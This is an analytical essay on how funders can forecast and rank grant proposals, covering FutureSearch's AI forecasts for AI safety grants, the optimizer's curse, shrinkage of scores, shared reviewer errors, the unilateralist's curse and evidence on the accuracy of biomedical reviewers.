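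For *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, FutureSearch used AI agents to search Manifund, other fundraising sites and organisations' own pages for open proposals. It kept 18, with requests ranging from $50,000 to $2.9 million, for work that included technical research, journalism and political campaigns. For each proposal, the forecaster predicted the results if a hypothetical donor gave nothing, part of the request, or all of it. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total, and the forecaster read an average of 39 web pages per proposal.

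FutureSearch wanted one question to suit nearly every proposal, so it asked whether, by the end of 2028, a named outsider would take a costly, publicly documented action that relied on the project's new work. Passing citations and social media attention don't count. FutureSearch then wrote a specific version for each proposal. The campaign group ControlAI would need 250 sitting parliamentarians from the European Parliament or the G7 countries other than the US to back its public statements. Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, would need two leading AI developers or government institutes to document that they had used its tools in official evaluations.

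The forecaster gave ControlAI a 39% chance without the grant, 54% with $250,000 and 70% with the full $1 million. It estimated that 120 to 130 qualifying parliamentarians had already signed, so the group needed about four more a month for 29 months. It expected the first $250,000 to add 25 to 45 signatures, mostly by expanding work in Canada and Germany.

A project that gets a gift of $0 may still have money from other donors, who may have given already or may give later. According to FutureSearch, Thane Ruthenis, an independent researcher on the list, had raised about $52,000 on Manifund before the exercise.

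### Why the forecast has to be causal

When a donor asks how likely a project is to succeed "if I fund it", the answer can easily reflect more than the effect of the money. Donors try to pick good projects, so a donor's decision to fund a project is evidence that it is good. A forecaster who uses that evidence will give a higher probability of success even if the money makes no difference.

Suppose half of all proposals like the detector are strong and half are weak. Strong ones succeed 60% of the time with a grant and 40% without, while weak ones succeed 20% of the time with a grant and 10% without. A careful donor funds four in five of the strong ones and one in five of the weak ones. The funded projects then succeed 52% of the time and the others 16%, a gap of 36 points. But funding every proposal instead of none would raise the success rate only from 25% to 40%, or 15 points. The other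 21 points come from the donor's skill at choosing.

The 15-point gap is the effect of the grant, whereas the 36-point gap is a correlation. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay on using prediction markets to make decisions, illustrates the difference with vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels have lower death rates, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking supplements helps only a little.

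FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives a more extreme example. It asked the AI model Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion of damage if the US passed a law before the end of 2026 to pause the training of advanced models, and how likely if it didn't. The answers were 62% and 8%. Claude gave such a law a 1.5% chance of passing. Its higher forecast was based on the view that Congress would act so quickly only after some great shock, which would also make a disaster likely, and not on the pause itself causing one.

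FutureSearch tries to prevent this by instructing the forecaster to imagine advising someone who is about to decide, and to treat each choice as a separate hypothetical. The company says this works only if a single person is deciding, shares what they know, decides soon, and can't easily reverse the decision. An individual donor usually meets these conditions, but a fund whose managers vote on each grant has no single decision-maker. FutureSearch describes its approach as "not grounded in theory but in practice" and offers no test showing that the instruction removes the bias.

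Sharing information is probably the most important of these conditions. As *Decision Selection Bias* points out, the two kinds of forecast differ only when the decision depends on information the forecaster lacks. The problem returns if a donor has heard something worrying about an applicant and doesn't tell the forecaster.

Even a causal forecast depends on what the donor assumes other funders will do. By default, the forecaster includes their reactions to the gift, but FutureSearch's manual, *Decision*, explains how to change this. A donor could specify that nobody else will replace a rejected grant, which should usually lower the forecast for $0 and make the gift look more effective. In ControlAI's case, the forecaster treated a large public gift as a signal that would attract other donors. Some of the 31-point gain may come from their money, while the cost includes only the donor's $1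 million. Open Philanthropy's tuberculosis estimate avoided this mismatch by dividing the benefit by everyone's spending.

### Ranking by total gain and by gain per dollar

FutureSearch sorted the proposals by the difference between their forecasts with full funding and with $0. This table shows ten of the 18, re-ranked by percentage points gained per $100,000.

| Proposal and outcome | Request | Chance at $0 | Chance if fully funded | Gain (points) | Gain per $100,000 |
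|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp: recognised safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 10 | 20 |
| Abram Demski: two safety groups adopt his theoretical research | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 11 | 7.6 |
| Token taxes: an official document cites its policy memo | $370,000 | 41% | 62% | 21 | 5.7 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk: two outside publications build on its research | $400,000 | 38% | 55% | 17 | 4.3 |
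| ControlAI: 250 parliamentarians sign | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 31 | 3.1 |
| Evitable: two politicians or civil-society groups join or cite its campaigns | $1.49 million | 57% | 83% | 26 | 1.7 |
| GPAI Policy Lab: an outside body uses or cites its method for verifying AI training | $2.47 million | 11% | 27% | 16 | 0.6 |
| Transluce: two developers or institutes document using its tools | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | 10 | 0.5 |
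| Timaeus: two outside groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 3 | 0.5 |
| Forethought: two official policy documents act on its research | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% | 9 | 0.3 |

ControlAI has the largest total gain but ranks sixth of the 18 in gain per dollar. AI Safety Camp, which runs part-time research projects for newcomers, gains as much as Transluce for about a fortieth of the money. Timaeus gains little because it has merged into a larger, well-funded nonprofit.

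The forecasts for partial funding suggest that a donor should often give less than the full request. ControlAI's first $250,000 is forecast to add 6 points per $100,000, and the other $750,000 about 2 points per $100,000. For GPAI Policy Lab, the forecast is 2 points per $100,000 for the first $250,000 and 0.5 for the rest of its request. SFF's recommenders draw this fall in marginal value as curves.

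However, dividing by cost mostly favors small requests. Across all 18 proposals, the four smallest requests average $141,000 and a gain of 9 points. The four largest average $2.2 million, about 16 times as much, and a gain of 15 points. Small projects may make better use of money, but the forecaster may also be reacting more to the idea of "full funding" than to the dollar amount, in which case almost any small request would look cost-effective.

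### Why neither order ranks impact

FutureSearch warns that its ranking does not show which proposals are most worthy. The same is true of the ranking per dollar, because a gain in probability does not measure the value of the outcome. For Transluce to match AI Safety Camp per dollar, its outcome would have to be worth 39 times as much. That is conceivable, since Transluce's outcome involves the companies that build the most advanced models, while AI Safety Camp's could involve two small research groups. Donors have to judge the value of each outcome themselves, as FAS's reviewers did when they scored each milestone.

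The gain also depends on where FutureSearch set the target. If the number of ControlAI's signatories at the end of 2028 follows a bell curve, and $250,000 would add 35 signatories (the middle of the forecaster's range), the three published probabilities imply an average of about 224 signatories without the donor and 298 with the full $1 million. Those 74 extra signatories raise the chance of reaching FutureSearch's target of 250 by 31 percentage points. They would raise it by only about 16 points if the target were 150, because the group would probably reach that anyway, and by about 11 if the target were 400.

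Uptake is only a proxy for impact, and public uptake is a narrower measure still. According to the forecast, many organisations already used Transluce's tools privately, and funding would help mainly by promoting disclosure rules that led developers to document this use. Most of the 10-point gain could therefore come from better record-keeping. Similarly, the AI Futures Project's target excludes citations of *AI 2027*, the group's widely read scenario, because the scenario came out before August 2026.

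FutureSearch didn't score projects that the question didn't suit, including the community space Mox and Doom Debates, which tries to raise public awareness of AI risk. A donor who used the table as a shortlist would therefore never consider them. FutureSearch did score AI Safety Camp, which ranks first per dollar, although the question suits it badly too. Much of the point of training newcomers is that somebody later hires them, and the camp's question explicitly excluded hiring.

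If funders paid for forecasts like these, applicants could target the forecast outcomes directly. ControlAI could pursue the parliamentarians who sign most readily instead of those with the most influence over AI policy. A research group could ask a friendly organisation to build something small on its work. FutureSearch's criteria prevent some of this by excluding co-authors and affiliates, but they can't rule out favours. The risk was small in this exercise because FutureSearch chose the outcomes itself and did not contact the applicants.

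FutureSearch also admits that the forecaster spends little effort on warning signs that barely change the probability. For example, an advocacy group might reach its 250 signatures while antagonising the ministers who write the laws, or two institutes might adopt a lab's software even though the lab's director mistreats staff. Either problem could be a good reason to refuse a grant, and a donor would have to look for it separately.

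### What anyone can check, and when

None of the 18 forecasts has resolved, and FutureSearch expects to wait until the end of 2028. The company says its forecaster beats the leading general-purpose AI agents on thousands of other questions. That is some reason to trust the individual probabilities, but less reason to trust the differences between them.

For three proposals, FutureSearch gave the same task to Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic. Their forecasts at $0 were close for Transluce (25% from Claude Code and 21% from FutureSearch) but not for ControlAI (55% and 39%) or GPAI Policy Lab (28% and 11%). Claude Code had accepted ControlAI's own count of its supporters, but it also found favourable evidence about GPAI Policy Lab that FutureSearch's forecaster had missed, including that the lab's chief executive sits on an EU panel advising on the AI Act. The two larger differences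 are about the size of the typical gain from full funding. They would matter less if each forecaster made the same error at every funding level, because the error would cancel when the gain is calculated.

The results in 2028 won't show the gains either, because each project will have received only one amount of money. A funder could measure the effect of its grants by choosing at random among similar proposals. *Decision Selection Bias* suggests randomizing on a small scale for decisions made by prediction markets, by rejecting at random about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead. A grantmaker could do this with proposals just above its bar, where a wrong rejection does the least harm, though it would need many such proposals to detect a difference of 10 points.

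### Can language models predict whether research will work?

FutureSearch asked whether outsiders would use a project's results. A funder also wants to know whether the research will produce results at all. Machine learning is a good field for testing forecasts of this because many experiments finish within days.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models descriptions of two competing methods from the same paper and asked which had performed better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and let it look up earlier papers. On 1,585 new pairs, each with at least one method published after the model's training data ended, it chose correctly 77% of the time. Without the special training it managed just over half. (Open Philanthropy and Eric and Wendy Schmidt, who also fund AI safety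 research, supported the study.)

The researchers also recruited 25 experts and took the majority view of five of them on each of 45 pairs. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained model on 29 (64.4%). On 33 pairs from unpublished research, which the model could not have seen, it got 21 right. This is the most realistic test but the least conclusive, because random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

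The untrained models may have been better than their scores suggest, because Wen and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the better method both times. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used the same rule in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* and note that random guessing then scores 25%. They trained a much smaller model on pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks. It scored 77.1%, against 61.1% for GPT-5, but neither reached 50% on pairs from other fields such as speech synthesis. The second test included closer contests, which explains some of the drop. Still, a funder can't assume that a model trained on one kind of research will be as good at judging another.

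Knowing which of two methods is better doesn't tell a funder how much better it is. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) asked five current models to predict how a working program would score after a proposed change. It had 269 usable results from eight small tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time, and its predictions shared 49% of their variation with the results. The paper estimates that funding the idea this model ranked highest in a large set would capture about 70% of the gain from the best idea.

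Real proposals would probably be harder to judge. The researchers had requested that half of the ideas make the score worse, whereas every applicant hopes to improve something. The models also saw the exact code for each change, which a funder rarely has.

Bansal and colleagues found that every model underestimated large changes. When the real change was large, Opus 5.5 predicted about 60% of it on average. But a funder starts from the prediction, and the same figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of a given size, the real change averaged about 80% of that size. A funder should therefore scale the model's predictions down, even though the model underestimates the biggest successes.

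*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested predictions in longer projects, where a model could see the results of earlier experiments. Models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models' errors were about halfway between the error from repeating the previous score and the minimum error set by random variation that no forecaster could predict. The test takes the research problem as given, so it doesn't measure whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving, which AI safety funders also have to judge.

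Past results help language models rank new experiments much more accurately. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, assembled 2,653 records of experiments on nine AI systems. They scored how well a model's ranking of new experiments matched the true order, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Across five of the systems, showing the model records of earlier experiments on the same system raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.77. In one case, 34 records raised the score from 0.48 to 0.62. In a separate test on one system, the weakest of 13 models with records did better than the strongest without them, and extra reasoning time helped much less than records did.

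An AI safety funder could build similar records from its old proposals and their results, but it would first have to follow up on its grants and judge them consistently. The records would also differ from one another far more than experiments on a single system do.

A funder that pays in stages can wait for early results before deciding whether to pay the rest. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a small version of this decision by showing 11 models the first fifth of a training run and asking them to predict the rest. On a scale where 0 means no better than assuming nothing will change and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.66 on smooth measures of training error. It scored 0.43 on the noisier rewards used in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. No method reliably identified the runs that were going to fail, which is what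 a funder most needs to know before making the second payment.

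## A constructed funding round: how errors in the scores distort the ranking

Votes, curves and forecasts all produce scores that contain errors. A funder can't see these errors because it never learns the true value of most proposals. In an invented round the true values are known, so the errors' effect on the ranking is easy to calculate.

Suppose 1,000 applicants ask for equal sums and a funder can afford 100 of them. The projects' true values follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of the projects lie within 1 unit of the average. Each score is the project's true value plus an error. The errors follow the same distribution and are unrelated to the true values, so the scores are unbiased and any given project is as likely to be overrated as underrated. The funder pays for the 100 projects with the highest scores.

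### What the winners are worth

The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. In any normal distribution, the top tenth starts 1.28 standard deviations above the mean and averages 1.755 above it. This gives:

funding bar = 1.28 × 1.41 = 1.81

winners' average score = 1.755 × 1.41 = 2.48

True value and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of any score. The winners' average score is 2.48, so their average true value is 1.24, half of what the funder expected.

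Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The options that look best tend to be overestimated, because a high score partly reflects high value and partly a lucky error. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*. The top-scoring project's score is at least as high as that of the truly best project, and its true value is no higher, so its error (score minus true value) is at least as large. The best project's error averages zero, so the top-scoring project's error averages zero or more.

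The curse grows with the number of options. In an example from Smith and Winkler that Ben-Haim reproduces, all the options have the same true value. On average, the highest of three estimates is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and the highest of ten by 1.54.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) notes in *The optimizer's curse* that the mistake is in the forecast of what the choice will achieve, and that the choice itself may still be the best one available. That is true in this round. Choosing 100 projects at random would give an average value of 0, and choosing with perfect knowledge would give 1.755. Choosing by score achieves 71% of that possible gain. But only about 47 of the 100 chosen projects are among the true best 100, and about five are worse than the average applicant.

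Many of the mistakes happen near the bar. A funded project that scores 1.9 has only a 54% chance of really being better than an unfunded one that scores 1.7. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, propose drawing lots in such cases. Their method estimates each proposal's rank and a range with a 50% chance of containing it. Proposals whose range overlaps the funding line enter the lottery. Heyard and colleagues describe the 50% as a political choice that keeps the lottery small.

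Researchers often overlook the curse too. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the journal *Management Science* and found that all but two estimated the benefits of their chosen policy in a way that is prone to the curse.

### Shrinking the scores

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards the average of similar projects. If m is that average, τ² the variance of true values and σ² the variance of the error, the best estimate of a project's value is:

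m + (score − m) × τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

In this round m is 0 and both variances are 1, so the funder should halve every score. The winners' average of 2.48 becomes 1.24, which is correct.

Halving every score leaves the order unchanged, so the funder would pick the same 100 projects. The order can change when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose a speculative project scores 3 with an error variance of 3, and a well-understood one scores 2 with an error variance of 0.5:

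speculative project: 3 × 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.75

well-understood project: 2 × 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5) = 1.33

A funder that ranked by raw score would choose the wrong project. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated this kind of choice 10,000 times with 15 speculative projects and 15 well-understood ones. True values were equally spread in both groups, but the errors in the speculative projects' estimates were four times as large. A speculative project had the highest estimate 93% of the time. Always choosing the well-understood project with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the project with the highest estimate overall. After shrinkage, a well-understood project ranked first 90% of the time.

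This matters for AI safety because reviewers can judge a re-run of a published test much more accurately than a new theory of alignment. In the simulation, though, the true values of speculative projects were assumed to be no more spread out than those of other projects. If they are also four times as spread out, the scores of speculative projects deserve as much trust as the other scores.

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, used shrinkage to argue against ranking charities by rough calculations. He compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second restaurant more, but a donor who takes charity estimates literally is reasoning like someone who chooses the first.

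His argument is strongest against enormous claims. Suppose someone estimates that a project is worth X, and the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X as well. With the true values of this round, the shrunk estimate is:

X ÷ (X² + 1)

A claim of 3 shrinks to 0.3, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 100 to about 0.01. Beyond a certain point, a bigger claim makes the project look worse. This is a problem for anyone who multiplies a guessed reduction in risk by billions of lives.

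The philosopher Toby Ord agreed in the comments that rough estimates need adjusting, but objected that it is wrong to assume a normal distribution for such extreme cases. If projects of enormous value are more common than they would be under a normal distribution, a funder should discount large claims less.

The funder must also estimate m and τ², which describe its prior, meaning what it believes about projects of this kind before it reads the proposal. David Barry, a reader of Karnofsky's post, showed how much the prior matters. He took an estimate that a charity saves a life for $100 and assumed that it fell in the top 5% of charities. The typical charity then saves a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but for $260 if they differ by a factor of 10.

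*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, argues that the correction works only for organisations with plenty of data on past estimates and measured results. Few philanthropic funders have such data. Karnofsky had conceded that a formal calculation is rarely possible, and preferred to use his intuition as the prior. The analyst replies that this is ordinary careful judgement, and that calling it a Bayesian adjustment makes it sound more rigorous than it is.

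The objection is fair, but a funder that leaves its scores alone is also guessing, because it treats every error as zero. A funder can at least check how wrong its prior would have to be to change a decision. In the example above, the speculative project should rank first only if the variance of true values is more than 4.5, rather than the 1 used there. GiveWell adjusts its estimate for deworming programmes, whose estimated effect on income comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. According to titotal, GiveWell multiplies that effect by 0.13. GiveWell doesn't make a general adjustment for having picked the best-looking programmes, partly because it believes close scrutiny already removes much of the error.

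### Why funded projects make the scores look worse

A funder that wanted data for its prior could compare the results of its grants with their original scores. The usual measure is a correlation, which is 0 when two quantities have no linear relationship and 1 when they have a perfect increasing one. Among all 1,000 applicants, the correlation between scores and true values is 0.71. Among the 100 funded projects it is 0.38, even though the reviewers are just as good.

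Scores correlate less with true value among the winners than among all applicants because of range restriction. A project's true value is half its score plus a remainder that the score can't predict. Among all applicants, each part has a variance of 0.5, so scores explain half of the variation in value, and the correlation is √0.5, or 0.71. The winners' scores are bunched together above the bar, which reduces the variance of half the score to 0.085. The remainder still has a variance of 0.5, so scores explain 0.085 out of 0.585, or 14%, and the correlation is √0.145, or 0.38.

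In practice the funder would observe an even weaker correlation between scores and results, because it also measures results imperfectly. If its measurements have an error variance of 1, the correlation falls to 0.50 among all applicants and 0.23 among the winners. A funder that followed up 20 of its 100 grants would find a statistically significant correlation only about one time in six. It could easily conclude that its reviewers' scores were worthless.

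A funder that has kept the scores of rejected applicants can calculate how much range restriction has lowered the correlation. The calculation assumes that it funded strictly by score and that an extra point means the same at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Real funders don't fund strictly by score. Wang (2026) points out in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* that the low-scoring projects they fund are not a random sample of low scorers, and that funders often renegotiate projects after the review. Scores may therefore be useful even when a study of real grants reports a weak correlation among the winners.

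Range restriction can also lower estimates of how much reviewers agree. *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024), which presents software for analysing ratings, shows that these estimates can fall to zero among similarly good proposals even when reviewers agree adequately across the full range of proposals.

### Errors that reviewers share

The obvious way to improve the scores is to average more reviewers. If their errors are independent, two reviewers halve the error variance and ten reduce it to a tenth. But suppose that half of each reviewer's error variance is common to all of them, perhaps because they all overrate the same fashionable method. Averaging removes only the individual half, so with n reviewers the error variance is:

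0.5 + 0.5 ÷ n

The table shows the average true value of the 100 funded projects.

| Reviewers per proposal | All errors independent | Half the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1.57 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 1.67 | 1.41 |
| No limit | 1.75 | 1.43 |

Reviewers who share half their error do no better, however many there are, than two reviewers whose errors are independent. A funder with such reviewers would gain more from adding one with a different background than from adding ten more of the same kind.

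AI safety reviewers can make the same mistake for many reasons. They may have trained in the same small community, expect powerful AI at about the same time, or call the same referee. Reviewers who rely on the same AI summaries, as some of SFF's did, will also share the summaries' errors.

Agreement between reviewers doesn't reveal this problem. In the original round, two reviewers' scores would correlate at 0.5. If half their error is shared, the correlation rises to 0.75, although neither reviewer is more accurate. Low agreement is more informative because it limits how accurate a single reviewer can be. According to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), correlations between real grant reviewers are often between 0.2 and 0.4. If reviewers are equally accurate, a single reviewer's score can correlate with true value at no more than the square root of those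 figures, or 0.45 to 0.63. The invented reviewers are more accurate than that, with a correlation of 0.71.

One reviewer can also make the same error on many proposals. A strict reviewer who takes a point off every score does no harm if all proposals get the same reviewers, but makes the ranking unfair if they don't. The model that Heyard and colleagues use estimates how strict each reviewer is and adjusts for it, but it can't detect a mistake that all the reviewers make.

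Some errors affect a whole group of projects. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for one research project that all depend on the same estimate of technical success. If that estimate is too high, it inflates every plan's score equally and leaves their order unchanged. For the same reason, a fund that overrates interpretability can still rank interpretability projects correctly against one another, but will choose too many of them over work on AI policy.

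### When a few projects hold most of the value

A bell curve has too few extreme values to match hits-based funders' belief that a handful of projects achieve most of the good. Suppose instead that the natural logarithm of a project's value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. A project one standard deviation above the median is then worth 7.4 times as much as the median project, and a project two standard deviations above is worth 55 times as much. The top 10% of projects account for 76% of the total value, and the top 1% account for 37%.

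Nobody has measured this for AI safety, and the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption. With a standard deviation of 1, the top tenth would hold 39%.

If reviewers score the logarithm of value, and their errors are as large relative to the spread as before, the 100 funded projects account for 55% of the total value. Perfect scores would have raised that to 76%. About two of the ten best proposals go unfunded, and those ten are worth, on average, 37 times as much as an average project. A wasted grant loses the funder one grant, so rejecting one of the best proposals is usually a much bigger mistake. It is also harder to notice, because funders rarely follow up the proposals they reject.

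Errors in the scores therefore strengthen the case for funding more projects. The next 100 proposals in the ranking would hold 11% of the total value if the scores were perfect, but they hold 16% with these scores because the errors have moved some of the hits down the list. A funder that can't afford another 100 grants could review again the proposals just below the bar that would be extremely valuable if they worked.

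This doesn't justify believing every applicant who promises a huge success. titotal points out that the curse is milder when true values have a long tail, but worse when the errors have one. SFF's rule, which lets one enthusiast fund a project, is especially vulnerable to long-tailed errors.

### Harmful projects and several funders

A missed hit matters more than a wasted grant only if the worst a project can do is waste money. Suppose a project would do more harm than good, perhaps by publishing a technique that mostly helps developers build more powerful models. Five funders consider it independently, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it good. The project needs only one of them, so the chance that it goes ahead is:

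1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when each member of a group can act alone, even if no one is selfish or biased. In one of their examples, many people could have released rabbits in Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, and a single landowner who expected little harm started a plague by releasing them in 1859.

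Bostrom and colleagues recommend sharing information first, so that funders can correct one another's mistakes. If that isn't possible, each funder should set a higher bar. Its decision matters only when nobody else would fund the project, and the others' lower estimates then suggest that its own is too high. They calculate the best bar for the same distributions as in the constructed round, where a project with a value below zero does harm. A lone funder should accept any project that scores above 0. With two funders the bar should be 0.54, and with four it should be 1.

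The five funders' errors are probably not fully independent. If all five made the same error, the harmful project's chance of funding would be 20% instead of 67%. Shared errors make a panel's average less accurate, but they also make it less likely that one funder will back a harmful project that the others rejected.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues instead that acting alone is usually beneficial. Having several independent funders also helps good projects. If each of five funders has only a 50% chance of recognising a good project, the project still has a 97% chance of being funded. Whether independent funders do more good than harm depends on how common harmful proposals are and how much damage they do. Giving every member of a group a veto creates the reverse problem. If each of five people has a 20% chance of wrongly blocking a good project, at least one of them will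 block it 67% of the time.

Adverse selection is a different problem, because the other funders have already decided. Suppose a funder gives a project a score of 2.48, for which the best estimate of true value is normally 1.24. It then learns that another funder turned the project down. If that funder was equally accurate and also funded the top tenth of the 1,000 projects, the best estimate falls to 1.03. If four such funders independently turned the project down, the estimate falls to 0.68.

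A funder that has lowered its estimate in this way shouldn't also raise its funding bar to correct for the unilateralist's curse, because that would count the same rejections twice. Before lowering the estimate, the funder should find out whether the other funders assessed the project. If they never received the proposal, or declined it only because it was outside their remit, the estimate should stay at 1.24.

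## Do reviewers' scores predict results? Evidence from biomedical funders

The reviewers' accuracy in the constructed round was an assumption. Measuring real reviewers' accuracy requires thousands of scored proposals and a record of what each project later produced, and no AI safety funder has published anything close to that. Biomedical funders have scored proposals for decades, and their grantees name the grant in the resulting papers, so researchers can match scores with publications and citations. These measures are weak evidence of impact, but they show whether reviewers can predict any of a project's results.

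### What the Novo Nordisk Foundation's reviewers predicted

The most detailed evidence comes from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder of medical research in Denmark. *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) analysed 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals that the foundation received between 2012 and 2018. (Franzoni is one of the two economists whose method FAS adapted.) The foundation's 72 reviewers scored proposals alone before their committees met, normally from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). Earlier studies had only a panel's collective score, so they couldn't compare different kinds of reviewer.

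Franzoni and colleagues adjusted each score for the average in its funding call, then sorted the scores into fifths from best to worst. For the funded projects, they recorded papers, citations, citations relative to the field, and attention in the news, social media and policy documents. Every project had at least five years to produce results.

Franzoni and colleagues measured expertise separately for each pairing of reviewer and proposal. A language model converted the proposal's title and summary into a list of numbers representing their meaning, and did the same for the reviewer's earlier papers. The more similar the two lists were, the higher the reviewer's expertise rating, up to 1 for a perfect match. One specialist in hormones and metabolism had a rating of 0.41 for a proposal about brain disorders, 0.78 for one about bowel cancer and 0.93 for one about pre-diabetes. They called a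 reviewer an expert on a proposal if the rating was in the top quarter, which meant 0.83 or above.

Only 2,495 of the evaluations were of projects that won funding. A project that wins despite a poor score from one reviewer probably had other merits, such as a colleague's enthusiasm, so funded projects with poor scores are unusually good for their scores. This makes the scores look less predictive than they are. Franzoni and colleagues corrected for it in two steps:

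1. They estimated each proposal's chance of funding from its score, its size, the competition and the reviewer's workload that month, which ranged from 1 to 189 proposals.
2. They estimated how results depended on scores, with an extra term for the hidden merits that a project with a low chance of funding must have had to win.

The correction relies on reviewers' workload. Proposals that went to busy reviewers were less likely to win funding, and Franzoni and colleagues assume that workload had no other connection with the quality of the research. That is plausible because staff decided how many proposals each reviewer got, but a popular call might have both increased workloads and attracted a different kind of applicant. Even without the correction, experts' scores predicted results better than other reviewers' scores did.

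Across all reviewers, a 20% worse score was associated with about 11% fewer citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Scores had no clear relation to the other three results. The table shows experts and other reviewers separately.

| Change in results when the score is one fifth worse | Experts | Other reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | −18% | −2% |
| Citations | −46% | −8% |
| Citations relative to the field | −35% | −4% |
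| Attention outside academia | −35% | −6% |

None of the other reviewers' figures is distinguishable from zero. (Franzoni and colleagues give larger effects for experts, including 63% fewer citations, because they read logarithmic coefficients directly as percentages. The table converts them.)

The difference between experts and other reviewers is less sharp than it appears in the table. When the researchers treated expertise as a matter of degree, reviewers whose expertise was an average match for the proposal also predicted results, though less well. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* seemed to have more influence on funding decisions, but their scores did not predict results any better than other reviewers' scores.

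Nearly all of this evidence concerns the difference between very good scores and good ones, because 89% of the experts' evaluations of funded projects were in their best two fifths. Before any correction, funded projects in the experts' best fifth typically earned just under 30 citations, compared with about 15 in the second fifth and slightly more than that in the third. Among other reviewers, the typical count rose slightly as scores worsened across the same three fifths.

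### Right about the order, wrong about the level

Experts ranked projects better, but their scores were further off on average. To see how both can be true, suppose an expert expects three projects to earn 100, 60 and 20 citations, and they earn 50, 30 and 10. The expert ranked the projects correctly but predicted twice as many citations as each one earned. A colleague who expects 30 citations from each project makes smaller errors on average but doesn't help the funder choose between them.

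If the expert had scored every proposal, the funder could have corrected for the inflation by halving the forecasts. Inflated scores distort the ranking when different people score different proposals, because a subject with an enthusiastic specialist on the committee gets higher scores than a subject without one. Experts at the foundation gave 22% of proposals a score in the best fifth, compared with 17% for other reviewers, and their scores had more influence on the decision.

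Franzoni and colleagues divided reviewers' scores and projects' results into fifths, then measured error as the number of fifths between a score and the project's result. For citations, experts' highest scores were off by an average of 2.2 fifths and other reviewers' by 2.0. They conclude that experts are accurate when they score a project low but prone to large overestimates when they score it high.

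Both halves of that conclusion call for caution. Reviewers had placed half of the funded projects in the best fifth of applicants, but only a fifth of funded projects can be in the best fifth for results. Even if results were unrelated to scores, a best score would be off by 2.0 on average, so much of the measured error is built into the comparison. The experts' figure is worse than that partly because the projects they reviewed earned fewer citations overall. There is also little evidence about the experts' negative advice, because the foundation funded so few projects against it that only 14 evaluations are in their worst two fifths.

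Franzoni and colleagues checked whether experts overrated novel, risky work and found no sign of it. They suggest that experts may exaggerate the importance of their own subject, favour proposals that fit their expectations, or deliberately promote their field. In each case, adding more experts from the same field wouldn't remove the error.

Forecasts in social science are similarly mixed. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) examined forecasts for 100 projects and found that people overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was a good guide to which effects were larger. Forecasters with expertise in the field were no more accurate than those without it.

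One possible reason for the different finding about expertise is that Novo Nordisk's staff chose who reviewed each proposal. Experts may have received more mainstream proposals, whose results are easier to predict. A randomised trial could settle this, and Franzoni (2025) registered one in December 2025, titled *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*. The researchers look for biomedical scientists competent to judge at least one proposal close to their own work and one further from it. They randomly assign each scientist one of the two kinds, ask them to predict the project's results, and compare the errors. They also plan to test whether averaging predictions across larger groups helps.

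The plan requires at least 490 reviews, enough to detect a difference in errors of just over a third of a standard deviation, so the trial could miss a smaller benefit from expertise. The trial was due to run until mid-March 2026, according to *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes* (Franzoni and Stanaj, 2026). Franzoni and Stanaj do not appear to have published the results yet.

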